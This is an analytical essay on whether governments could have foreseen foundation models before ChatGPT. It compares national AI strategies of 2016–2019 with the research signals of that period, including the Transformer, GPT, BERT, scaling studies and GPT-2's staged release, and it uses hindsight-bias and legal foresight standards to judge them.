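# Whether governments could have foreseen foundation models before 2022

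## What there was to foresee, and what counts as a failure to foresee it

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that its developers train once, at great cost, on broad data, and that they or others then adapt to many tasks. The best-known foundation models work with language. Companies and universities built them from about 2018 and published much of their work. By the end of 2021, the technology had a name, and there were papers about it and products that used it. Over the same years, more than 60 governments issued national plans for AI. Most of those plans neither mention large language models nor provide for them.

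In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a foundation model. According to *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the release started a worldwide race to build similar products and made governments worry about their economies, security and societies. The European Union moved to regulate. Taiwan paid for its own language model, and France put about $44 million into chips for a public supercomputer. It is fair to ask whether officials should have been ready sooner, but the answer depends a good deal on what they are supposed to have missed.

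### From one task to many

In the mid-2010s, a team that wanted a computer to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, or to find company names in a news report, built a system for that job. People labelled examples by hand, and the system learned from them to label new examples, a method called supervised learning. Neural networks had made these systems much better since about 2013, but until 2018 teams still built a labelled dataset and a model for each task, according to *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (Manning, 2022). The cost of labelling limited how much data a system could learn from.

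A language model can be trained without people labelling the data. It is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, so it can also write text, one piece at a time. (Some models learn by filling in blanks instead.) The text already contains the right answer, so a computer can generate and mark billions of these exercises, which researchers call self-supervised learning. According to Manning, this works because almost any knowledge helps with prediction, since grammar, the meanings of words and facts about the world all narrow down what can come next.

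This long first stage is called pre-training, and it is the most general and most expensive part of making a model. The next stage is adaptation, which from 2018 to 2020 usually meant fine-tuning, a short round of training on labelled examples of a specific task. With GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, a user could often get the same effect without further training by typing an instruction or a few examples into the prompt. Using examples this way is called few-shot learning. Researchers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

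Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) because "language model" had become too narrow. Researchers were already applying the same methods to images, speech and protein sequences. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a later paper on how a regulator might distinguish such models from others, identifies them by the breadth of their training data and the range of tasks they can perform. By this reasoning, a model trained only on weather records is narrow in its data, and one that only composes music is narrow in its use.

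The basic ingredients were old. Neural networks and self-supervised learning go back decades, as Bommasani and colleagues point out themselves. They credit the change to scale, which took faster chips, far more training data and the Transformer, a network design that makes good use of those chips. The main public signals, most of which appear in their history of the field, fit on a short list:

- 2017: Google researchers publish the Transformer.
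- 2018: OpenAI releases GPT, its first pre-trained language model of this kind.
- 2018: Google releases BERT.
- 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2.
- 2019: Google's search engine starts to use BERT.
- 2020: OpenAI researchers publish scaling laws for language models.
- 2020: OpenAI announces GPT-3.
- 2020: Google Translate moves to a single model for all its languages.
- 2021: OpenAI presents CLIP and DALL·E, which combine text and images.
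- 2021: GitHub launches Copilot, a programming assistant based on an OpenAI model.
- August 2021: The Stanford group publishes its report on foundation models.

### What a government writes down

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for research, investment, skills and rules in AI. Canada issued the first in 2017. Within about five years, more than 60 countries had issued one, according to *G20.AI* (2022) by ORF, an Indian think tank. The ministry for information technology, for the economy or for science and education usually drafts the strategy, according to *An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021), a survey for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Most governments set a goal and add a plan of action. China's goal, for example, was to become a global centre of AI innovation by 2030.

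Officials rarely write these documents alone. Galindo-Romero, Perset and Nishigata (2021) report in *State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles* that the European Commission appointed a committee of 52 experts and the French government consulted more than 400. Much of a ministry's knowledge of AI therefore comes from its advisers.

The plans also tend to be organized by sector. Health care was a priority in all 21 countries that Galindo and colleagues tabulated, and transport was a priority in nearly all of them. This approach makes sense if every application needs its own data and its own system, but less sense if one model can serve hospitals, railways and tax offices at once. Galindo and colleagues do call AI a "general-purpose technology", but economists use that phrase for a technology with uses in many industries, such as electricity. Someone could firmly believe that AI fits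 this description and still expect each industry to build its own narrow systems.

A published strategy is limited evidence of what its drafters foresaw. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cautions that published strategies show policy intent, not actual progress. The caution applies to omissions too. If a 2019 strategy does not mention language models, its drafters may never have heard of them, may have considered them unimportant, or may have left the matter to a research agency. The omission does not show what probability they would have given if asked.

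### Three targets

People who investigate surprises in foreign policy separate the elements of an event before they judge anyone for missing it. Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020), in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, ask who was surprised, in what way and when. They call a surprise complete if nobody gave the event even a low probability, and partial if people expected some of its elements and got others wrong. King's College London's *What lessons to learn for intelligence production and use in German foreign policy* applies the idea to the rise of the jihadist group ISIS in 2014. It rates the fall of Mosul as a partial surprise for Berlin, but the discovery that the group's advance affected German interests as a significant surprise.

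There were at least three things to foresee about foundation models. One was that pre-trained models, each adapted to many tasks, would become the main form of AI. This had partly happened by August 2021, when Bommasani and colleagues wrote that almost all the best language-processing systems were adaptations of a few models such as BERT. Only the pattern's spread to the rest of AI remained to be foreseen.

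Foreseeing that such models would grow much more capable as developers made them larger was a different matter. The scaling-law papers of 2020 gave formulas for part of this, relating a model's size, data and training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in training) to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. But a lower loss does not show which abilities a model will have, so an observer could be confident that larger models would be better and still have little idea what they would be better at. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, describe GPT-3's ability to take on a new task from a prompt as something its makers had neither trained for nor expected.

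Another development to foresee was mass use, with hundreds of millions of people soon talking to these models through a chat window. Papers on loss or parameters could not settle whether this would happen, because it depended on a product and its customers. Generative AI, which produces text or images, reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report released* (2026). Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2021 of "impending widespread deployment", but their examples were a search engine and a programming assistant.

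Manning's essay shows how much the verdict depends on which development governments were supposed to foresee. Manning, then director of Stanford's AI laboratory, published it in spring 2022, some months before ChatGPT. He seems to have drafted part of it in June 2021, since he quotes a newspaper article from that month as "today's". He predicted that specialised versions of a small number of foundation models would handle most information processing, and that people might adapt them with plain instructions. That was an excellent forecast of the main form of AI. But he also expected the models to remain limited, without a human-level ability for careful logical or causal reasoning, and in this he underestimated them. He correctly expected mass use but was vague about when it would come, writing that people would get their "first glimpses" of a more general AI "in the coming decade". A minister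 who had taken his advice would have been well prepared for the spread of foundation models but underprepared for how capable they became.

### The foresight standard

The England and Wales Court of Appeal dealt with the problem of hindsight in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). In October 1947 two men went into a hospital in Chesterfield for minor operations, and the spinal anaesthetic left both paralysed from the waist down. The hospital had kept the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. A textbook first alerted British anaesthetists to this danger in 1951. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," and the judges cleared the anaesthetist because a competent anaesthetist of 1947 would not have known of the risk.

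The foresight standard is to judge a decision only by what a competent person could have known at the time. The fact that a forecast came true does not show that it was reasonable to make. For foundation models, a sensible cut-off is 31 December 2021, eleven months before ChatGPT's release.

In the hospital case, a deep dye in the phenol would have exposed the leak. The manufacturer of the anaesthetic used such a dye, analytical chemists knew of the method, and American publications had mentioned colouring. The anaesthetist had never heard of it, and the judges did not hold that against him. So for AI, it matters whether information was publicly available, had been presented to officials in a briefing, hearing or consultation reply, or was believed by the experts whom officials consulted.

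The further a result got towards being known and believed in government, the stronger the charge of failure. If it appeared only in a technical paper, a ministry can be blamed for little, except perhaps for employing no one who read such papers. If officials were briefed on the result but their advisers thought little of it, following the advisers was reasonable, and the complaint is really about the choice of advisers. Inaction by officials looks like plain failure only where the advisers believed the result and said so.

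The American inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 found a case of the middle kind, in which the idea was written down inside the government but the people assessing it thought it unlikely. According to *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration had listed a suicide hijacking among their scenarios in August 1999 but judged it an unlikely "option of last resort". Richard Clarke, then the senior White House official for counterterrorism, testified that one more warning of this sort would have been hard to spot among tens of thousands.

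The weak point in the standard is the word "competent". It seems fair to expect more foresight from a government than from an anaesthetist in a provincial hospital, who has patients to see, because a government can pay people to look ahead. Some did. Galindo-Romero and colleagues list Austria, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States as countries with bodies for technology foresight or impact assessment. But if nearly every government overlooked the same thing, a test based on ordinary practice would find none of them at fault, however easy the thing was to find. The best remedy is to compare them with any public body that had the same papers and acted on language models before the end of 2021, since its actions are evidence of what the others could have done.

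Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to overestimate how predictable it was. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) gives the example of a doctor who has seen a tumour on a recent X-ray and testifies that a colleague should have spotted it on an earlier, apparently clean one. The patient's present doctor should learn from the later X-ray, but it is a mistake to judge the earlier doctor as if they had seen it too. Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, wrote in a line quoted by the 9/11 Commission: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." A list that runs from the Transformer to the Stanford report has this bias because it leaves out every AI result of those years that looked just as promising and led nowhere.

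### Forecast and preparation

A forecast gives a probability for an event, while a preparation is an action that helps if the event occurs. The phrase "failure to foresee" blurs this distinction, but a government can have good reason to prepare for an event it forecasts as unlikely. If an event has probability *p*, and being ready for it would save an amount *B*, then a preparation that costs *C* is worthwhile on average whenever *p* × *B* is greater than *C*. For example, at a probability of one in ten, spending 1 million makes sense if readiness would save more than 10 million.

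People also sometimes imagine an event and do nothing about it. American air-defence planners once considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas would crash into the Pentagon. They dropped the idea early on because they thought it was too unrealistic and would distract from their main scenario, a war in Korea. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed such surprises partly on people who cannot rise to an occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion–which is usually too late" (quoted in SKMurphy, *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

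Ikani (2022), writing for European intelligence analysts and decision-makers, recommends habits that don't depend on correct predictions. Governments should set aside some resources for a sudden surge, and analysts should keep asking "what if" and work out which signs they would expect to see of a radically different future. But Clarke's tens of thousands of warnings were all, in some sense, things to prepare for, and no ministry could afford to prepare for everything. Some preparations for language models would have cost little in 2021, however, such as assigning a few staff to try out each new model and report on it, or adding a clause to a draft law to cover systems with no single purpose. An official who put the chance of a mass-market chatbot by 2025 at one in ten would have made a respectable forecast, and would still have had good reason to make both preparations.

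## 2016 to 2018: the first national strategies and the evidence then available

The first government plans for AI treated language as a handful of separate tasks, such as translation and speech recognition, each to be done by its own system. That was a fair description of the technology for most of these three years. The evidence against it appeared mainly between June 2017 and October 2018, scattered across papers on different subjects.

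### What four governments expected

On 12 October 2016, after a series of public workshops and requests for comment, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Inside Privacy, *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). *Preparing for the Future* divided AI into narrow AI, which does a specific job such as playing a game, translating or driving a car, and general AI, which would match a person across the whole range of mental work. The White House agreed with what it took to be the industry consensus that general AI was at least decades away. The division had no category for the foundation models that followed, which were built for no particular job but were still well short of a human mind. A second White House report that December also described progress task by task, and expected machines to match or beat people on "more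 and more tasks" over the next 20 years.

The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016, three months before President Obama left office. The report allowed for error in its forecasts. It recommended that a committee of officials watch for milestones in AI and report them to senior staff, and that companies tell the government when a milestone was close.

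France's plan came from someone much closer to the science, the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani. He led a six-month mission for the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, and reported in March 2018. His report, which the government published under the banner AI for Humanity, lists language processing and image analysis as the fields that had probably gained most from deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), and mentions translation, understanding and even the generation of text. But Villani's introduction also lists understanding natural language among the successes AI had already achieved, next to chess and Go. A reader would have learned that language mattered, but not that it would soon become far more important. For economic policy, Villani recommended concentrating on health, transport, the environment and defence.

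The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* of 26 April 2018 was mainly a financing agreement. More than 50 companies and organisations contributed to a package worth almost £1 billion, including 1,000 government-funded doctorates, according to a government press release. Sector deals were partnerships meant to raise a sector's productivity, so the format treated AI as one industry among others. A year later, the government's examples of what AI could do were medical diagnosis, speech recognition and translation.

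Germany's plan, published sixteen months after China's, is the most explicit of the four about its expectations for AI. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), the German Federal Government chose to support "weak" AI, meaning systems that solve specific problems. It listed five fields: automated proof, expert systems, pattern recognition, robotics, and interaction between people and machines. The last included language, images and gestures. The government intended to spend about €3 billion by 2025 and create at least 100 professorships. It wrote that reliable predictions about AI research over the next few years were impossible, so it would fund a broad base of research rather than bet on any one approach.

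That was a sensible way to deal with uncertainty. But although the government had declined to forecast a few years of research, it wrote in the chapter on training that humans "will always be superior to technical systems" at creativity and communication, among other things. It concluded that schools and courses should put more weight on social and creative skills.

Some German measures were still relevant to language models. The government promised to change copyright law so that companies as well as universities could mine text for machine learning. It also planned research on detecting automatically generated content and wanted transparency in "robot journalism". It had other reasons for these plans, but a government that had foreseen foundation models might well have made the same ones.

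### The Transformer, GPT and BERT

In June 2017, Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. The leading translation programs of the time read a sentence one word after another and kept a running summary of it. Each step had to wait for the one before, which wasted chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. The Transformer handles all the words of a training text together:

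1. The program cuts the text into words or parts of words. It turns each piece into a list of numbers and adds a code for the piece's position.
2. From each list it computes three more, called the query, the key and the value.
3. It compares each piece's query with the keys of the other pieces. A close match gets a large weight. In "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", the word "it" should end up with a large weight on "trophy".
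4. It adds up the values according to these weights, so that the numbers for "it" now carry information about the trophy.
5. A small neural network processes each result, and the program repeats the whole procedure through several layers.
6. When the model writes, the last layer gives a probability for every possible next piece.

Researchers call steps 3 and 4 together attention, written softmax(*QKᵀ*/√*d*)*V*, where *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of a key, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The model learns from examples how to compute the queries, keys and values. Vaswani and colleagues trained their best translation model in three and a half days on eight chips. They presented it, accurately, as a translator that performed better and took less computation to train, and an official who heard of it in 2017 would have had little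 reason to see it as anything else.

A year later, in June 2018, OpenAI used the design for a more general model, GPT, which had 117 million parameters and was trained to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books. OpenAI then fine-tuned it for twelve language tasks and beat the best earlier results on nine. Google's BERT followed in October. It was trained to fill in missing words and, after fine-tuning, set records on eleven tasks. Image researchers had for years fine-tuned networks that others had already trained on large photo collections. GPT and BERT showed that this approach also worked for language and that the first stage of training didn't need labels, though each task still needed its own fine-tuned copy of the model.

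The German government had little time to take BERT into account in its national strategy. It held its expert forum on research in September 2018, a month before BERT was released, and published the strategy a month after the release.

### Two measurements of scale

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (December 2017), Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu studied how much a system gains from more data. They trained models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on datasets of increasing size. In all four fields, the error fell along a power law, roughly *E* = *a* × *m*⁻ᵇ, where *m* is the amount of data and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not seem to make it steeper.

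The exponent *b* lay between about 0.07 and 0.35. At 0.35, doubling the data cuts the error by about a fifth. At 0.07, it cuts the error by only 5%, and halving the error would take some 20,000 times as much data. Language modelling was at the slow end of this range, so its progress would be predictable but looked likely to need the most data. Hestness and colleagues also measured error rather than skill, a limitation that would also apply to the scaling laws of 2020.

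OpenAI's *AI and compute*, a blog post of 16 May 2018, estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. (The original post gave 3.5 months, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.) If compute had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law for chips, it would have grown sevenfold. Better chips explained part of the actual growth, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

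*AI and Compute* said it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon end, but its own figures show that it could not last long. It put the cost of the hardware behind the largest runs at a few million dollars and the world's yearly spending on hardware at $1 trillion. If compute grew tenfold a year and chip prices stayed constant, a $5 million machine would become a $500 billion machine in five years. Growth slowed almost at once. The forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* counts less than one doubling in the compute used for the largest runs from 2018 to 2021, when the trend implied about ten.

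OpenAI's post also did not single out language. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which play board games, were at the top of its graph. The Transformer was in an appendix, among results that had needed only modest compute. OpenAI estimated that it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days (one is about 10²⁰ operations), compared with roughly 79 for an earlier neural translation system. An official could have studied the graph closely and still have expected the next giant system to play games. The British strategy of 2021 linked to the graph, so someone working on it had presumably studied it.

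### What researchers expected

A ministry without time to read technical papers could have used a survey of researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to every researcher who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences of 2015 and could be reached. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. They resembled a sample of non-respondents in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin, which makes the low response rate less worrying.

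The questionnaire covered 32 milestones, and a random subset of at least 24 people answered questions about each. Some gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. Others gave the chance of success within 10, 25 and 50 years. The two forms produced different forecasts when they should have produced the same ones, and Grace and colleagues averaged over them. They fitted a curve to each person's answers, combined the curves, and reported the year in which the combined probability reached 50%.

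| Task | Even chance by | When AI managed it |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 2024 | About 2023 for most text in the major languages |
| Writing a high-school essay | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Writing a bestselling book | 2049 | Not scored here |

The dates in the last column are a matter of judgement. Microsoft researchers announced in March 2018 that they had equalled professional translators, but only on news articles translated from Chinese into English. For essays, the best evidence is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI reported that it got the top mark in an advanced American school exam in history, which includes essays, but only 2 out of 5 in English literature.

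The researchers forecast these two tasks well. Their dates were slightly too late, but they answered a year before the Transformer existed, and anyone who planned around those dates would have been roughly ready. German officials, whose budget ran to 2025, could have read that machines had an even chance of writing good school essays by 2026.

The survey was less useful for predicting the form AI would take. Respondents gave separate forecasts for each "narrow" milestone and for machines that beat people at every task. The combined forecast gave even odds of such machines within 45 years. No question covered when a single system would translate, write essays and answer questions. The forecast dates for the essay and the bestseller were 23 years apart, which suggests that respondents thought of the two as quite different problems.

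### What Congress heard in June 2018

American legislators heard about the growth of training compute six weeks after OpenAI published its figures. On 26 June 2018, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, testified at a hearing on AI held by two subcommittees of the House science committee (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). He told them that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, and compared this to a phone battery's life increasing from a day to 800 years. He expected the growth to continue for another five years on existing types of hardware. This forecast was firmer than the one in OpenAI's post, and it proved wrong.

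Legislators also heard about pre-training, though not by that name. Brockman said that one of OpenAI's recent networks had "learned by reading 7,000 books". The written version, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, adds that such systems can learn from freely available, unlabeled text. The network was GPT, then two weeks old, and Brockman gave it a sentence in a statement mostly about video games and artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defined as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. He listed scientific experiments, the design of drugs and cars, surgery, and fleets of self-driving vehicles as hard tasks that AI might take on next, but did not mention writing.

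His main advice was to measure progress in AI so that governments could plan from forecasts rather than intuition. In April, his colleague Jack Clark had made measurement and forecasting one of the three themes of his testimony to another House subcommittee (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2018).

But the members also received a written statement from Jaime Carbonell, who directed the Language Technologies Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and was ill. He wrote that AI systems in use had to be retrained from scratch for each task, even after learning a very similar one. He called transfer learning, the reuse of what a system has learned on one task for another, a "small but important step". He also described it as a common myth that AI is the same thing as deep neural networks, because several methods, including neural networks, had already dominated the field and then fallen out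 of favour. Barbara Comstock, who chaired the hearing, said in her opening statement that general AI was decades away.

Carbonell had worked in AI for more than 40 years and co-founded three AI companies, so he had no obvious reason to play the technology down. Brockman's company clearly stood to benefit if people thought it was close to a major advance. A legislator could reasonably have given more weight to Carbonell, who was right about most systems then in use.

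### What a good adviser could have told a drafter by December 2018

An adviser who had read the GPT and BERT papers could have said that a single model trained on raw text now served as the starting point for many language tasks. Plans organized by sector might therefore need revision wherever the work consisted of reading and writing. The adviser could also have cited the survey to say that machines would probably write passable essays by the mid-2020s, and OpenAI's post to warn that the largest experiments might soon cost more than a university could pay, even if the growth in computing slowed.

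Predicting GPT-3 would have taken much more. Someone would have had to combine Baidu's curves, OpenAI's compute figures and Google's translation network, and conclude that a far larger Transformer trained on far more text would learn skills it hadn't been trained for. No published experiment had shown this. The largest of these models had 340 million parameters, about a five-hundredth of GPT-3's size, and still needed fine-tuning. A few people at OpenAI were willing to bet on the idea, but a ministry could hardly have been expected to do the same.

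The more modest advice would have changed some details. The German Federal Government was already planning an observatory to track how AI spread through workplaces and society. With a few more staff, it could also have followed AI research, much as the White House had proposed in 2016. The sentence about creativity and communication should also have been removed. The survey had been public for a year and a half, and the researchers in it gave machines an even chance of writing a bestseller by 2049, when people then at school would still be of working age.

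## 2019: GPT-2 and what governments took from it

In February 2019 OpenAI published the kind of experiment that had been missing at the end of 2018. GPT-2 was a large Transformer trained only to predict the next word of web pages. It could also translate, summarise and answer questions without being trained for those tasks, though it did most of them badly. OpenAI had built the model in four sizes, and the larger ones were better at nearly every task. The US Congress received a written account of these results within four months, for a hearing about faked videos.

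### Learning tasks from web pages

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) suspected that a good enough language model could do without the fine-tuning that GPT and BERT needed, because web pages contain many examples of people performing tasks. A news report may quote a politician in French and then give the English, and a model will predict the English better if it has learned to translate. A system for one task estimates *p*(output | input), the probability of each output given the input. A general system also has to take the task into account, so it estimates *p*(output | input, task). With a language model, the description of the task can be part of the text.

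The researchers wanted text with as many of these accidental lessons as possible, but existing scrapes of the web contained too much gibberish. So they collected pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, keeping only those whose links had earned at least three points from other users. That left 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They removed Wikipedia because many tests draw on it.

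Radford and colleagues then tested the finished model on tasks it had not been trained for. To get a summary, they typed "TL;DR:" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") after a news article. To get a translation, they typed some English sentences with their French equivalents, then an English sentence on its own. The translation prompt was already few-shot learning, more than a year before GPT-3, though they did not single it out.

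GPT-2 did best at predicting text, the task it was trained for. It set records on seven of eight standard text collections, often beating models trained on those collections. In reading comprehension it scored 55 out of 100, compared with 89 for people. That equalled or beat three of four older systems that had learned from 127,000 labelled questions, although GPT-2 often relied on shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage.

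The other results were poor. GPT-2's summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article, and they got details wrong, such as the number of cars in a crash. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, while systems that looked up answers in documents managed 30 to 50%. Its translations from French scored about a third as high as those of the best system that had learned without translated examples. Even that was better than the researchers expected, because they had tried to remove all foreign-language pages and had left only about 10 megabytes of French. They judged the model's performance without task-specific training "far from use-able" in practice.

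### Four sizes

All four models had essentially the same design and the same training text. The smallest was as big as GPT and the next as big as the largest BERT. The table gives their scores on three of the tests. In the last-word test, the model has to supply the final word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read at least 50 words of context. In the children's book test, it picks a missing noun from ten options. Perplexity measures the uncertainty in a model's predictions. A perplexity of 36 is equivalent to choosing among 36 equally likely words, so lower is better.

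| Parameters | Last word correct | Missing noun correct | Perplexity on newspaper text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | 87.7% | 65.9 |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 92.4% | 47.3 |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 93.5% | 40.3 |
| 1,542 million | 63.2% | 93.3% | 35.8 |
| Best earlier system | 59.2% | 85.7% | 46.5 |

Comparing scores from models that differ mainly in size shows how much a further increase in size is likely to help, which a single model's score cannot show. Across the GPT-2 models, which covered a thirteenfold range of sizes, most scores were still improving at the largest size. The models also did about as well on web pages they had never seen as on the pages they had trained on, which suggested that the gains would continue. A model that has learned all it can from its data starts to memorise it and does better on the familiar pages. So even the largest model still had more to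 learn from the same 40 gigabytes.

Radford and colleagues compared their results with Baidu's 2017 error curves and saw similar, though much noisier, trends in the separate tasks, continuing past a billion parameters. From this new evidence, a reader could expect a bigger model to improve at translation, reading and factual questions together, without anyone having chosen those skills.

It was harder to say how much better the larger models were. Radford and colleagues described performance as rising in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, which means an equal gain from each doubling. But on the last-word test, the gain from a doubling fell from about six percentage points to four, then three, and the children's book score had stopped rising. The smallest model answered no more than 1% of factual questions correctly, so someone could describe the largest model's result as a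 fivefold improvement or as a 96% failure rate. I would not call an official careless for choosing the second description.

In its public announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI predicted further gains from more computing power and data. It also listed likely uses, including writing assistants and "more capable dialogue agents".

### The staged release

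At first, OpenAI released only the smallest GPT-2 model. It feared that people would use the largest one to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce abuse and spam in bulk. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss when to publish such systems.

A day later, Jeremy Howard of the teaching group fast.ai reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that academics who worked on language were largely negative. They held that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. In August, MIT Technology Review still described a field divided over whether withholding the model was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt.

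The academics had reason to criticize GPT-2's design, which was GPT's with a few changes. But the comparison across model sizes was new, and it did not depend on OpenAI's motives. Even so, an official who called a university that February would probably have been advised to ignore the whole affair.

OpenAI released the next larger version in May, the third in August and the full model in November. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the full GPT-2. OpenAI noted in its August update that a developer had also used GPT-2 to build a program that completed programmers' code.

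OpenAI's partners had meanwhile studied GPT-2's dangers. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged its news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, although a person had selected some of the better GPT-2 samples. In a later survey by the same researchers, people rated the credibility of text from the three largest versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, in order of model size. The small gain between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on.

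In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That could mean the caution was unnecessary or that it worked, and there was no second GPT-2 released all at once to compare with. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's longer report on the episode, lists what OpenAI had learned about the model's benefits, including help with prose and programming, among the reasons for going ahead. Still, the five findings announced with the full model were about persuasion, misuse, detection and bias. Someone who followed the story through those announcements would have learned a good deal about fake news but little about what a model ten times larger might do.

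### The hearing of June 2019

On 13 June 2019 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on deepfakes, realistic forgeries made with AI. Little of the transcript, the House Intelligence Committee's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), concerns text. The chairman, Adam Schiff, opened with clips of a cloned voice, a face swap and portraits of people who did not exist. He also raised the possibility that a "troll farm" would use text-generating algorithms to flood social media with false stories. But members were more concerned with a crudely edited video of the Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, that had drawn millions of views on Facebook in 48 hours. They asked whether platforms should remove such videos, how to detect them and whether the United States could extradite the people who made them.

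Jack Clark, by then OpenAI's policy director, was one of four witnesses. He included text in his definition of synthetic media, but no one said the name GPT-2 aloud.

In his written statement, however, Clark gave GPT-2 its own section and explained that OpenAI had built it as part of its research towards artificial general intelligence. He wrote that it had learned to translate, summarise and answer questions, among other things, by predicting words. The most important fact about GPT-2 for anyone planning ahead was in a footnote, where he added that larger models tended to be better at a variety of tasks and produced longer, more coherent text.

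Clark also asked the government to hire people to measure AI progress in areas that mattered to national security. OpenAI had made a similar request in the GPT-2 announcement. Late in the hearing, Representative Val Demings asked how the intelligence agencies should assess and forecast the technology. Clint Watts, a specialist in disinformation, advised them to watch hostile actors and to post someone in Tel Aviv, where companies were developing many of the tools. Clark said that researchers published the techniques openly, so their rate of improvement would be easy to track numerically. Demings had run out of time, and the next member returned to extradition.

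Clark testified on 26 June 2019 at a House science committee hearing on AI's effects on society. He repeated OpenAI's figures on training compute and called for a public forecasting service for AI, like the one for weather. But his written overview of recent progress covered images, speech and games. He had limited it to the kinds of AI attracting the most commercial interest, and even OpenAI's policy director evidently did not count language models among them.

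### A threat or a general technology

One reading of these events is that governments treated GPT-2 as a disinformation problem and so missed a general technology. Several American documents fit this reading. The Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2019), an October brief for members of Congress, defined deepfakes as realistic "photo, audio, video, and other forgeries", which did not mention text explicitly. The August 2020 update, *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2020), kept the definition after OpenAI had announced GPT-3. A brief on deepfakes from GAO, Congress's audit office, included in its suggested reading a 2019 British government paper on "audio-visual disinformation".

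This label was in use before officials adopted it. OpenAI compared GPT-2 with deepfakes in its announcement and suggested in a footnote that politicians might consider penalties for misuse. Two days later, *Text is the next horizon for deepfakes* (2019), from the news site Axios, presented the model as a source of fake news on an industrial scale. *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, from the think tank Brookings, also made the connection, starting with fake video and moving on to text.

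The hearing is also weaker evidence than it looks. Members had come to discuss deepfakes, and an intelligence committee is supposed to look for threats. The science committee had a broader subject and heard about computing power, while a national commission on AI and security was preparing its own interim report. So the reading fits the intelligence committee and the briefs on deepfakes, but it is too simple a description of governments in general.

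Machine-written propaganda was a reasonable worry, and Cornell's readers had found the articles convincing. But the worry led to questions about platforms and detection, which people could answer without asking what larger models would be able to do. By June 2019 the evidence about larger models was public, and a congressional committee had it in writing, but that evidence lacked support from the wider research community.

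### What researchers asked governments to fund

The clearest statement of what that community wanted in 2019 came from the Computing Community Consortium, which speaks for American computer scientists. Its 20-year plan, published as the Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, set out three research priorities: combining separate abilities in one system ("integrated intelligence"), making systems that work well with people ("meaningful interactions"), and making machines that can judge the limits of their own knowledge ("self-aware learning").

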